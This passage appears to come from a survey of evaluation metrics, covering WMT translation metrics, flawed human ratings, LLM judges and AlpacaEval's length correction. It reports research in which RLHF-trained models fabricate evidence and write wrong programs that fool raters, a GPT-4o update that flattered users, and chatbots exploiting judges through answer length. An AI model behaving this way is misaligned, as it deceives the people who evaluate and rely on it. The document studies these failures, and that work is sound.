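| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 | −0.009 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.789 | −0.002 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 | −0.003 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 | +0.060 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 | +0.045 |
| MetricX-25, reference-free version | 0.681 | 0.747 | +0.066 |
| Sentinel-cand | 0.572 | 0.684 | +0.112 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.526 | 0.551 | +0.025 |

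chrF's lead over COMET-22 shrank from 0.080 to 0.016, and its lead over MetricX-25 shrank from 0.078 to 0.030. Tuning therefore seems to explain most of the system-level gap, but not all of it, because the older metrics still led slightly on translations that nobody had tried to optimize.

Sentinel-cand complicates this explanation because it improved more than any other metric in the table, although developers have little reason to tune a translation system on a metric that does not use the source text. Tuning on COMET or MetricX may make translations more fluent without making them more accurate, so that any metric that strongly rewards fluency overrates them. This fits Kovacs and colleagues' finding that raters gave 2020s systems tuned with a single metric higher scores for fluency but lower scores for accuracy. Alternatively, the remaining systems may have differed more clearly in fluency,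 which made them easier to rank by fluency alone. The organizers' analysis cannot separate these two explanations.

Lavie and colleagues warned developers not to evaluate a system with a metric that played any role in its training.

The organizers also relied on automatic metrics to choose which systems' translations people would rate. They used the preliminary ranking by Kocmi and colleagues, giving slight priority to small, openly available models. Human evaluation then replaced that ranking, but only for the selected systems, so a good system with low metric scores might never have reached the raters. Some of the selected systems wrote in the wrong language.

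The comparison of tuned and untuned systems covers only the system level. It leaves open why the older metrics also led on single segments.

### Good references

Metrics such as chrF and BERTScore measure only similarity to a reference, so they should do better when the reference is good. In 2025, raters scored the references along with the machine translations. For five language pairs, the reference was the only entry in the top group. For English–Russian, English–Chinese and Czech–German, it ranked near the middle. In English–Chinese, for example, it shared ranks 11 to 13 out of 19.

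The organizers compared each metric's system-level agreement in these two groups of languages. For the five metrics based on shared words, characters or embeddings, agreement was 0.143 to 0.163 lower where the reference was poor. The drop was only 0.043 for COMET-22 and 0.030 for GPT-4.1. The metrics that improved most where references were poor were all reference-free. The two groups differ in their languages as well as their references, so not all of the drop is due to the references, but the contrast between the kinds of metric is still large.

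A weak reference makes a word-counting metric less reliable, because the metric penalizes translations that differ from the reference even when they are better. If the reference mistranslates "the bank raised its rate" as "the bank raised its price", a translation that repeats the mistake scores higher than a correct one. COMET-22 also takes the source text as input, which gives it some chance of detecting the error.

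The 2025 references, which professional translators wrote from scratch, thus helped the older metrics. They may also explain part of the change from 2024. Kim and colleagues checked how references had ranked in earlier MQM evaluations. In 2024, no reference came first in any of the three language pairs. The two English–German references ranked 6th and 9th out of 19, the English–Spanish reference 8th out of 15, and the Japanese–Chinese reference 2nd out of 15. But in 2022 and 2023, the reference ranked first in five of the six pairs and trained metrics still led, so good references alone are not enough to put chrF ahead.

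Kim and colleagues also tested how metrics react to errors in a reference. They damaged the reference for each machine translation in one of seven ways and counted how often the translation scored higher with the damaged reference than with the clean one. Averaged over the seven kinds of damage, this happened in 7% of cases for MetricX-24, 8% for XCOMET and 15% for chrF and BERTScore.

The trained metrics had the most trouble in two situations. When the reference was in an unrelated language, they still scored the translation higher in 12% to 14% of cases, while chrF and BERTScore never did. When the researchers replaced names in the reference with different ones, MetricX-24 scored the translation higher in 23% of cases and XCOMET in 27%. Amrhein and Sennrich had found a similar weakness in COMET by changing names in the translations instead of the references.

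The 98% figure for chrF on changed names is harder to believe. Changing a name in the reference should make it less similar to a correct translation, but chrF scores rose by 43 points on average. A language model made these changes and may have altered other wording too. If so, the trained metrics' results on this test are also less certain.

### Translations in the wrong language or script

Some systems in 2025 used the wrong language or script, writing Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri, or Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic. Raters often gave these translations scores near zero, but most metrics did not.

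Lavie and colleagues called a translation catastrophic if the first rater gave it less than 10 out of 100. For each metric, they looked for the score below which a developer should reject a translation to catch these cases. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of rejected translations that were catastrophic) and recall (the share of catastrophic translations that the threshold caught). They tested the second rater the same way. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

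| Judge | Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian | Icelandic | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second rater | 98 | 78 | 86 | 46 | 13 |
| Claude 4 | 77 | 61 | 73 | 49 | 16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 39 | 74 | 54 | 15 |
| COMETKiwi | 84 | 58 | 55 | 41 | 13 |
| MetricX-25 | 77 | 37 | 49 | 42 | 13 |
| COMET-22 | 79 | 30 | 42 | 44 | 12 |
| chrF | 80 | 36 | 17 | 41 | 9 |
| Sentinel-src | 76 | 18 | 8 | 26 | 13 |

On Serbian, the second rater reached 86%, twice the figure for COMET-22. The language models came closer to the rater than COMET-22 did, at 73% and 74%. The older metrics had no advantage. The 17% for chrF is surprisingly low, because a text in Latin letters shares almost no characters with a Cyrillic reference. Raters may not have treated every translation in the wrong script as catastrophic, in which case chrF also gave low scores to translations that raters accepted.

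The metrics' Arabic scores look much better than they are. Sentinel-src, which does not use the translation, reached 76%. Rejecting every translation would give the same score if about 61% of them were catastrophic. The other metrics' scores of 77% to 84% are therefore only a small improvement on rejecting everything, while the second rater's 98% is a real success.

For Russian, the second rater did no better than sentinel-src. When a translation is in the right language and script, two raters may disagree widely about what deserves less than 10 points, so a low F1 score is weak evidence that a metric is bad.

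The organizers chose each threshold after seeing the ratings, so a developer who has to set one in advance would do worse. A program that identifies a text's language and script would probably catch many of these translations with less computation than any quality metric, though Egyptian and Standard Arabic are hard to tell apart automatically.

### How large a lead has to be

Developers usually test whether one system's lead over another on a metric is statistically significant. Lavie and colleagues compared the lead that gives an 80% probability of a significant difference on the metric with the lead that gives an 80% probability that raters will also find a significant difference. They pooled the 14 language pairs with references.

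| Metric | Lead for the metric's own significance | Lead for significance among raters |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.87 | 3.0 |
| chrF | 0.66 | 2.8 |
| COMET-22 | 0.0041 | 0.017 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.64 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.5 | 6.1 |

Raters needed a lead three to five times as large as the one needed for statistical significance. If a new system is 1 BLEU point better than the old one, a significance test will probably confirm the improvement, but raters may well see none. The test only shows that the new system would score higher on BLEU again on similar texts, not that its translations are better. The pooled figures are too coarse to apply to one language pair, and the organizers stressed that these figures do not replace significance tests or human evaluation.

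### Languages without ratings

Systems usually translate less well into languages that raters have rarely covered, so a metric trained on past ratings can learn to give low scores even to good translations into those languages. The wider range of languages in 2025 may therefore have hurt COMET-22 and MetricX-25 more than chrF, which is not trained on ratings. Lavie and colleagues listed the range of languages among the possible causes of the reversal but did not test it separately.

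The 2026 contest added languages with no earlier ratings. To prepare their entry for Northern Sámi, a language of northern Scandinavia, Garland and Berger (*Pterodactyl*, 2026) took 2,000 text segments, left half intact, and damaged the rest with wrong punctuation, missing or extra words, and pieces of the source text. Neither speaks the language, and they acknowledged that the result was "nowhere near equivalent to a real development dataset". Random damage is also much easier to detect than a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning, as the history of dialogue metrics shows.

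Scores are also hard to compare across languages. If a metric gives a system 80 for German and 65 for Maasai, the Maasai translations may be worse, or the metric may give lower scores to Maasai. Human ratings do not show which is true, because each language has different raters, with different standards. In *XQ-MEval*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) built a dataset with translations of matching quality in several languages, and used it to adjust metrics so that their scores have similar distributions in each language. This depends on the quality actually matching. If the Maasai examples were worse than the German ones, the adjustment would hide a real difference.

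### The 2026 results

The reversal only partly held in 2026. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan translation team, reproduces results from the organizers' findings for eight priority language pairs.

| Metric | Segment level | System level |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.540 | 0.822 |
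| BERTScore | 0.496 | 0.858 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.426 | 0.724 |

At the system level, chrF again beat COMET-22, but its lead was 0.028, compared with 0.080 in 2025. XCOMET was further behind. At the segment level, COMET-22 was slightly ahead of chrF and well ahead of BERTScore, which had beaten COMET-22 the year before. The table in *Hy-MT3* doesn't include Google's MetricX, so it doesn't show how that metric compares with chrF.

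Several things changed between 2025 and 2026, so scores from the two years cannot be compared. The 2026 segment-level measure takes pairs of translations that raters saw on the same screen and computes the Pearson correlation between the differences in the metric's scores and the differences in the human scores. This gives a metric more credit for recognizing large differences, whereas the 2025 measure counted only the order and the ties. The change could be one reason language models went from some of the lowest segment-level results to the highest, though the newer models are probably also better judges.

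WMT's plan for 2026 also replaced human references with corrected or automatically selected machine translations. Such a reference probably resembles the output of the system that produced it, which would lead chrF to favour that system. chrF still ranked systems better than the trained metrics in the table did. This is evidence that its success in 2025 did not depend entirely on professional references.

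The best prompted language models now lead at both levels, but prompting a language model does not guarantee a better metric. In the Hunyuan team's table, an entry based on Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, averaged 0.697 over the two levels, below chrF's 0.746. This is an exception to the team's conclusion that all evaluators based on language models clearly outperform conventional metrics.

The team also compared their own evaluator, TransRubric, which prompts language models to list errors before giving a score, with ten annotators who had majored in English. Each annotator scored 651 translations between Chinese and English. For a typical translation, the ten scores had a standard deviation of about 16 points out of 100, compared with about 3 for ten runs of TransRubric. English experts then revised the annotators' scores and averaged them to produce a standard. On average, the annotators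 agreed with this standard on the order of 54.7% of pairs, and TransRubric agreed on 59.9%. Three annotators did better than TransRubric, but the standard may have favoured the annotators because it was based on their own scores.

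## When the human judgments are themselves wrong

A learned metric can misjudge a text in two ways. It may predict the raters' judgments badly, or it may predict them well when the raters themselves are wrong. These can be called copying error and rater error:

m − q = (m − h) + (h − q)

Here m is the metric's score, h is the average score that an unlimited number of similar raters would give, and q is the text's actual quality. The copying error is m − h, and the rater error is h − q.

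Collecting more ratings of the same kind helps a metric reproduce the ratings more accurately, but it doesn't correct errors the raters share. Suppose an answer deserves 60 out of 100, but raters give it 70 on average because it sounds confident. A metric trained on a few ratings might score it 64, and one trained on many might score it 70. The metric with more training data agrees better with the raters but is farther from the truth. To detect rater error, researchers need to compare the ratings with something more reliable, such as careful expert judgments or questions with known answers.

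### Professional translators and crowd ratings

In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators use MQM to re-annotate entries from the 2020 WMT contest, covering 1,418 English–German and 2,000 Chinese–English segments. Each segment had ten translations, including three by people for English–German and two for Chinese–English. Three professionals marked the errors in every translation and could see the whole document.

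The original WMT ratings came from researchers and translators for English–German and from crowd workers for Chinese–English. The crowd workers compared each translation with a reference without using the Chinese source. After quality control, WMT had less than one rating per segment on average. The table compares the two rankings for English–German. Lower MQM scores are better.

| Translation | WMT rank | MQM rank | MQM error score |
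|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Human A | 4 | 2 | 0.91 |
| Human P (paraphrase) | 10 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Tohoku | 3 | 4 | 2.02 |
| OPPO | 2 | 5 | 2.25 |
| eTranslation | 9 | 6 | 2.33 |
| Tencent | 6 | 7 | 2.35 |
| Huoshan | 7 | 8 | 2.45 |
| Online-B | 5 | 9 | 2.48 |
| Online-A | 8 | 10 | 2.99 |

The professionals put all three human translations first, but the WMT raters had put one of them, Human P, last. Linguists made Human P by rewording an existing reference as much as possible. Freitag and colleagues suggest that less expert raters prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. For Chinese–English, the WMT raters scored only one of the human translations and ranked it last of nine. The professionals again put both human translations first, with error scores of 3.43 and 3.62, compared with 5.03 for the best machine system.

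The two rankings agree on 29 of 45 pairs for English–German but only 18 of 36 for Chinese–English, which is no better than guessing. Leaving out the human translations raises agreement to about two thirds in both cases (14 of 21 and 18 of 28). Much of the Chinese–English disagreement therefore came from a single human translation that the crowd workers had underrated.

The WMT and MQM evaluations differed in their instructions and number of segments as well as their raters. Freitag and colleagues also had crowd workers and another group of professionals use the same 0-to-6 scale. For Chinese–English, the crowd workers gave all ten translations similar scores, from 4.83 to 5.11, and ranked a machine translation first and one of the human translations seventh. The professionals scored the human translations 4.34 and 4.29 and the best system 4.03. Expertise therefore seems to matter even when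 the scale is the same, although each segment also received three ratings from professionals and only one from crowd workers.

Most automatic metrics agreed with the professionals' MQM ranking better than the WMT raters did. For English–German systems, the metrics had an average tau of 0.637 with the MQM ranking and 0.436 with the WMT ranking. A metric can do better than the raters it learned from if their mistakes are mostly random, because training averages over many of them. But when the researchers added human translations to the comparison, the average tau with the MQM ranking fell to 0.123. The metrics, like the WMT raters, had underrated the human translations. Training on flawed ratings cannot be the only cause, because the average included untrained metrics such as BLEU and chrF.

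Human translations no longer always rank first. In a 2026 study by Zouhar and colleagues, professional translators rated ten English–Japanese translations of each text and scored Gemini 2.5 Pro higher than the human translator. The human translation ranked fifth when raters saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three together.

### How reliably people mark errors

Professionals also differ from one another. In the MQM study by Freitag and colleagues, the strictest Chinese–English rater gave an average of 6.27 penalty points and the most lenient gave 3.50, although all six rated similar amounts of output from every system. The researchers estimated that a reliable ranking takes about 950 ratings per system for English–German and 3,700 for Chinese–English.

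In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) studied this problem on a larger scale at Apple, comparing independent rounds of professional MQM annotation for 70 language pairs. They also used WMT data from 2023 and 2025. Agreement between people was mostly below a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The researchers acknowledge that this threshold may be unrealistic for such a difficult task.

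Two people often marked different errors in the same text. On the 2023 data, Almaghout and colleagues counted two marked passages as a match if they shared at least one character, but the F1 score between rounds of human annotation was still only 0.51, and 0.33 for minor errors. Four language models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.39 to 0.44 against the human annotators, and only 0.12 to 0.17 for minor errors. The low agreement on minor errors matters most for good systems, because they differ mainly in those errors.

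Even when human raters agree closely with each other, models may not be interchangeable with them. For Egyptian Arabic in the 2025 data, people agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha above 0.90, largely because they followed the instruction to give zero to translations in Modern Standard Arabic, of which there were many. The language models had the same instruction but gave these translations high scores. For Hindi and Thai, the human rounds hardly agreed, and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed much better with one round than with the other. The researchers concluded that one of the human rounds probably had problems. A model can thus help find bad ratings, but someone still has to check whether the model or the raters are wrong.

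### Confident answers seem more accurate

In chat, raters often lack the time or knowledge to check every claim, so an answer's tone can affect their judgment. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They asked five language models to write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in different styles, including a cautious, uncertain one and an authoritative, persuasive one. Crowd workers checked 1,500 answers for errors without seeing these instructions. The researchers checked 300 examples themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the share of answers with factual errors, excluding refusals.

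| Style | According to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found factual errors in assertive answers about twice as often as in cautious ones, but the crowd workers marked errors in assertive answers less than a third as often as in cautious ones. A metric that predicted the crowd workers' judgments perfectly would give higher scores to a style that made answers less accurate.

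The exact percentages are uncertain because the 300 checked examples cover five styles, about 60 per style, so each of the researchers' figures rests on perhaps a dozen errors. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and cautious answers tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes. But the crowd workers missed so many errors in ordinary and assertive answers that these problems are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

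In a separate experiment with 900 outputs, Hosking and colleagues compared overall quality ratings with ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, while factual errors and misstatements of the input had much less effect. General impressions also influenced the ratings for individual errors. Raters marked more factual errors when the researchers showed them an answer to a different prompt, although being off topic does not make a statement false. Asking raters to score each error individually therefore does not guarantee that each score measures only the error it is meant to measure.

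Assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68, but better answers may also sound more assertive, so this does not show that raters rewarded confidence. Llama 2 13B, which was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), sounded more assertive than the other models tested at the same rated quality. The models differed in too many other ways for this to show that RLHF was the cause.

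### Training answers to be convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when a developer trains a model on such judgments. The tasks were to answer two-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and argue for the answer, and to write short programs. The researchers knew the correct answers and had tests for the programs, so they could measure rater error directly.

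The researchers trained a 7B model for each task with PPO. For the questions, they used one reward model trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments, and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They had too few human ratings of the programs to train a reward model. Instead, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because they had noticed that people usually tried two or three simple ones.

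The researchers then sampled 250 questions per task. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. In the table, a rater error is any wrong judgment, and the last column shows how often raters accepted a wrong output.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Rater errors, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
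|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. After training, the model made up more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its programs were harder to read, and wrong ones more often passed the raters' own tests. Raters spent slightly longer on these programs than on those it wrote before training, so carelessness does not explain their extra mistakes.

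Later work has made these results look less typical of RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code and reran one of the three experiments. They found that the question-answering model received only the beginning of each passage, which was not enough to determine the right answer for about 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward models did not receive the passage at all, so they could reward a plausible argument but could not check it.

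Chandna and colleagues switched to a newer model, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the general reward model the full passages. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages short again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two experiments. They found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task had also been cut short.

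*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argued that many developers also shorten inputs, and that a reward model without the passage imitates people who have no time to check a long source. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment as a test of feedback from people who cannot check the facts, but it does not support the broader claim that standard RLHF usually has this effect. The finding that people accepted more wrong answers after training still stands, though the size of the increase probably depends heavily on the missing information.

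### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Flattery can mislead raters even when an answer makes no false claims about a passage or a program. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes an analysis of existing comparisons which found that people are more likely to prefer answers that match a user's views. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how this preference can enter the reward model and then the policy, but notes that most earlier evidence was observational.

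Training can turn a small preference into a large change in behaviour. Suppose 20% of a model's answers simply agree with the user, and these score 0.5 points higher than the rest. For the ideal policy under a KL penalty of strength β, the odds of an agreeing answer are then:

new odds = old odds × e^(0.5/β)

The share of agreeing answers doubles to about 40% when β is 0.5, and rises to 97% with a weaker penalty, such as a β of 0.1.

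OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because it made the model agree with users and flatter them too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

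The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It said that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. Suppose the main signal takes 1 point off for flattery and the user signal adds 2. Flattery then raises the combined reward once the user signal has more than a third of the total weight, even though the main signal has not changed.

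OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the update before release generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release checks tested for flattery. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trials were a poor check on the user ratings because both measured whether people liked the answers. Users who reward flattery with a thumbs-up may also prefer the flattering model in a trial. More participants would only have made the result look more certain. OpenAI said in its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

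OpenAI's account is strong evidence of what its tests missed, but weaker evidence of what caused the flattery. The company called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish how heavily it had weighted the thumbs-up data or any results from training without it. It said users' saved memories could also sometimes make flattery worse. Afterwards, it added tests for flattery to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when user trials look good.

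### Better ratings and their limits

Human judgments can still be useful for training metrics despite these failures. Several studies show that developers can improve the judgments themselves.

Clearer instructions help even professional raters. In a small trial, Zouhar and colleagues gave translators more detailed guidelines, a tutorial and a scale with described levels, and the average difference between two raters' scores fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models improved on every benchmark tested when developers verified the comparisons and followed clear rules for collecting them. When the data mixed pairs with opposite preferences, the reward models tended to learn superficial features such as formatting.

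Suggestions from a language model can help raters find errors. Almaghout and colleagues cite a study in which such suggestions raised the number of errors marked per translated segment from 0.5 to 1.6. But people may accept bad suggestions to save effort. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators who had to correct every AI-made label they marked as wrong made fewer corrections and missed more errors. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference.

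Combining several raters' judgments reduces random mistakes, as Stiennon and colleagues found with summaries, but it can make shared mistakes more likely. If each rater has a 70% chance of missing a false claim because it sounds confident, the majority of three independent raters will miss it 78% of the time, and the majority of nine will miss it 90% of the time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* warns that shared working conditions can also bias raters in the same direction, so checking whether they agree will not reveal the problem.

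When answers can be checked, rewarding correctness is the most direct protection against errors in human judgment. Wen and colleagues also trained their models with a reward for correctness instead of one based on human judgments. Correctness improved, and the increase in wrong outputs that people accepted was much smaller. On the reading questions, however, the explanations were often unconvincing, because the reward depended only on the final answer. Tests can show whether a program works, but not whether its explanation is clear or whether a short story is good.

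### When no single score is right

Some disagreement between raters is useful for training. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained four 13B reward models, each on 2,000 comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues' dataset. One training set had the comparisons with the highest agreement, one had those with the lowest, one had a mix of agreement levels matching the full dataset, and one was a random sample. The model trained on the mix was the most accurate on 1,267 held-out comparisons, and the model trained on the low-agreement set was the least accurate.

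The researchers suggest that a model learns only obvious differences from easy comparisons. The vote was 22 to 0 on one pair in the data and 11 to 11 on another, about where to go on a road trip. Removing every close comparison would leave few examples of subtle differences, but a model trained only on close comparisons would have little consistent preference to learn.

The training data also affected which kind of quality the reward models measured. On news summaries rated by experts, the best model trained on high-agreement comparisons had a tau of 0.75 with ratings of factual consistency and 0.35 with ratings of coherence. The model trained on the mix had a tau of 0.35 with factual consistency and 0.54 with coherence. Higher accuracy on held-out comparisons therefore did not mean that a reward model was better in every respect.

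Disagreement can also reflect different but reasonable views. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) found that experts judging the safety of AI responses disagreed because they applied different frameworks and norms. More training might not make such experts agree, and it would be unclear which of them should change their mind. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some raters forced to choose may have only a weak preference or none.

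Averaging ratings hides differences between readers. Suppose half of all readers give an informal answer 90 points and the other half give it 30, while everyone gives a formal answer 60. Both answers average 60, so a metric trained with squared error should learn to score them equally, even though the informal answer is good for some readers and bad for others. Using the majority's view instead can underrepresent smaller groups, as *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out.

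Some newer metrics predict the distribution of ratings instead of a single number. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains language models to predict the full range of human judgments. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) does something similar for reward models, after removing labels that contradict each other. Such a metric could distinguish the two answers in the example. A developer who wants to train one model for everyone would still have to decide how much weight to give each group's preferences, because rating data can't determine that.

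## Language models as judges: the case of AlpacaEval

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or compares texts according to written instructions. It can assess summaries, translations or chatbot answers without human ratings for the task, so a developer may not need to train a metric. Developers still need human judgments to find out which judge and instructions they can trust. The GPT-4 judge in AlpacaEval, a chatbot test from 2023, agreed with the majority of human raters more often than a single rater did, but chatbots could raise their scores just by writing longer answers.

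### Prompted, fine-tuned and reasoning judges

To use a prompted judge, a developer gives a general-purpose model the criteria and the text and asks for a verdict. Almaghout and colleagues describe an early example, GEMBA, which used simple prompts with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Without any training on translation ratings, GEMBA matched the best metrics of its time at ranking translation systems on the 2022 WMT data.

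To avoid ties between whole-number scores, Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, uses the probability P(r) that the model gives to each score r from 1 to 5:

score = Σ r × P(r)

Weighting each score by its probability can separate two texts that would both get a 4 if only the most likely score counted. If a model gives one text a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, that text scores 4.4, while a text with a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3 scores 3.6.

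Developers usually train chat models on human preferences, so a model prompted to act as a judge may already share some of the raters' tastes. Human ratings also influence the metric when a developer uses them to choose the best of several judges and prompts.

Fine-tuned judges learn from examples of correct verdicts, often made by people. According to *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025), developers often prefer them to prompted frontier models because they perform better despite being smaller and are less prone to common biases. But like BLEURT, they are at risk from quality drift.

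Reasoning judges write out an analysis before the verdict, and developers train them with reinforcement learning. *MR. Judge* (2025), which describes a judge for tasks with images, gives a typical reward:

reward = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format

Accuracy is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise, and format is 1 if the output has the required structure. The labels can come from human preferences or from problems with known answers. Bad reasoning that reaches the right verdict earns the full reward, so the written analysis may not be a sound explanation.

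*J1* (2025) reports that its judge listed criteria, wrote its own reference answers and rechecked the responses. The judge did better than the much larger DeepSeek-R1 on tasks without checkable answers, but worse on tasks with them. *J4R* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning alone is not enough for judging harder reasoning problems.

### How AlpacaEval computes a win rate

AlpacaEval grew out of *AlpacaFarm*, a project that simulated human feedback with language models at one forty-fifth of the cost of crowd workers. It has 805 instructions, chosen to represent what users typed into a public chatbot demo. The chatbot under test and a fixed baseline model both answer each instruction, and the judge compares the two answers:

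win rate = 100 × average of f(z_m, z_b, x) over all instructions

Here x is the instruction, z_m is the tested model's answer, z_b is the baseline's answer, and f is the judge's preference for z_m. In the original version, f was 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the baseline was OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and the judge was GPT-4. Version 2.0 uses GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge, and f is the probability the judge gives to z_m. The program shows the answers in random order.

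### Choosing the judge with human votes

To validate the judge, the developers had four crowd workers compare each of about 650 pairs of answers. They measured how often a judge agreed with the most common choice of three workers, and tested the fourth worker the same way. The table gives results from AlpacaEval's documentation. The third column covers pairs with a clear difference in length.

| Judge | Agreement | Chose the longer answer | Cost per 1,000 pairs |
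|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, AlpacaEval set-up | 69.2% | 68% | $13.60 |
| GPT-4, AlpacaFarm set-up | 66.4% | 60% | $15.30 |
| One crowd worker | 65.7% | 64% | $300 |
| GPT-4, LMSYS set-up | 65.3% | 74% | $13.90 |
| Always the longer answer | 62.2% | 100% | $0 |
| ChatGPT | 57.3% | 59% | $0.80 |

GPT-4's agreement with human votes varied by about 4 points with the prompt and set-up, so the votes affected the result even though nobody trained GPT-4 on them. A rule that considers only length came within 7 points of the best judge in the table. Another GPT-4 set-up reached 71.0% agreement and chose the longer answer 75% of the time. A developer who selected judges by agreement alone would have picked this set-up and ended up with a judge that had a stronger preference for length. The AlpacaEval developers suspected that the crowd workers were biased, and advised against judges that choose the longer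 answer more than about 70% of the time.

Taking the most common of four GPT-4 verdicts only slightly reduced disagreement with the human workers. This majority verdict differed from the workers' most common choice on 28.4% of pairs, compared with 30.8% for single verdicts. Some of this disagreement comes from noise in the human choice, which was based on only four votes per pair.

The choice of judge can also change how good a model appears. One chatbot from AlpacaFarm had a win rate of 41% against text-davinci-003 with GPT-4 as the judge, 47% with Claude and 60% with ChatGPT. All three judges still ranked GPT-4, Claude and ChatGPT at the top, in the same order.

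### Longer answers and a regression to correct for them

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, tested how easily a chatbot could raise its win rate by changing the length of its answers. They told the same models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows win rates in percent before and after their correction for length.

| Model | Concise, before → after | Standard, before → after | Detailed, before → after |
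|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |

GPT-4 Turbo is the baseline, so it scores 50% against itself. A one-line request for detail raised this to 64.3%.

The correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. Stiennon and colleagues had used a similar regression for summaries. Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

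P(m wins) = logistic[θ_m − θ_b + φ tanh((len(z_m) − len(z_b)) / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x]

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. The θ terms measure the overall strength of the model m and the baseline b. The middle term measures the effect of length, where s is the standard deviation of the length differences and φ is fitted for each model. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length matters less. In the last term, γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction, and the ψ terms let difficulty affect the two models differently.

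To get the corrected win rate, they set the length term to zero and average over the instructions:

corrected win rate = 100 × average of logistic[θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x]

Suppose that θ_m − θ_b is 0.2, φ is 0.8, and instruction difficulty has no effect. An answer longer than the baseline's by s then has a 69% chance of winning. If it is longer by 2s, the chance rises only to 73%. Without the length term, the chance is 55% in both cases.

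A developer could try to exploit the correction by cutting a chatbot's weak answers to a few characters, so that the regression attributes their losses to length. For GPT-4 answers shortened this way, a plain correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues added a penalty on large values of φ, which reduced the win rate to 12.2% but did not remove the advantage.

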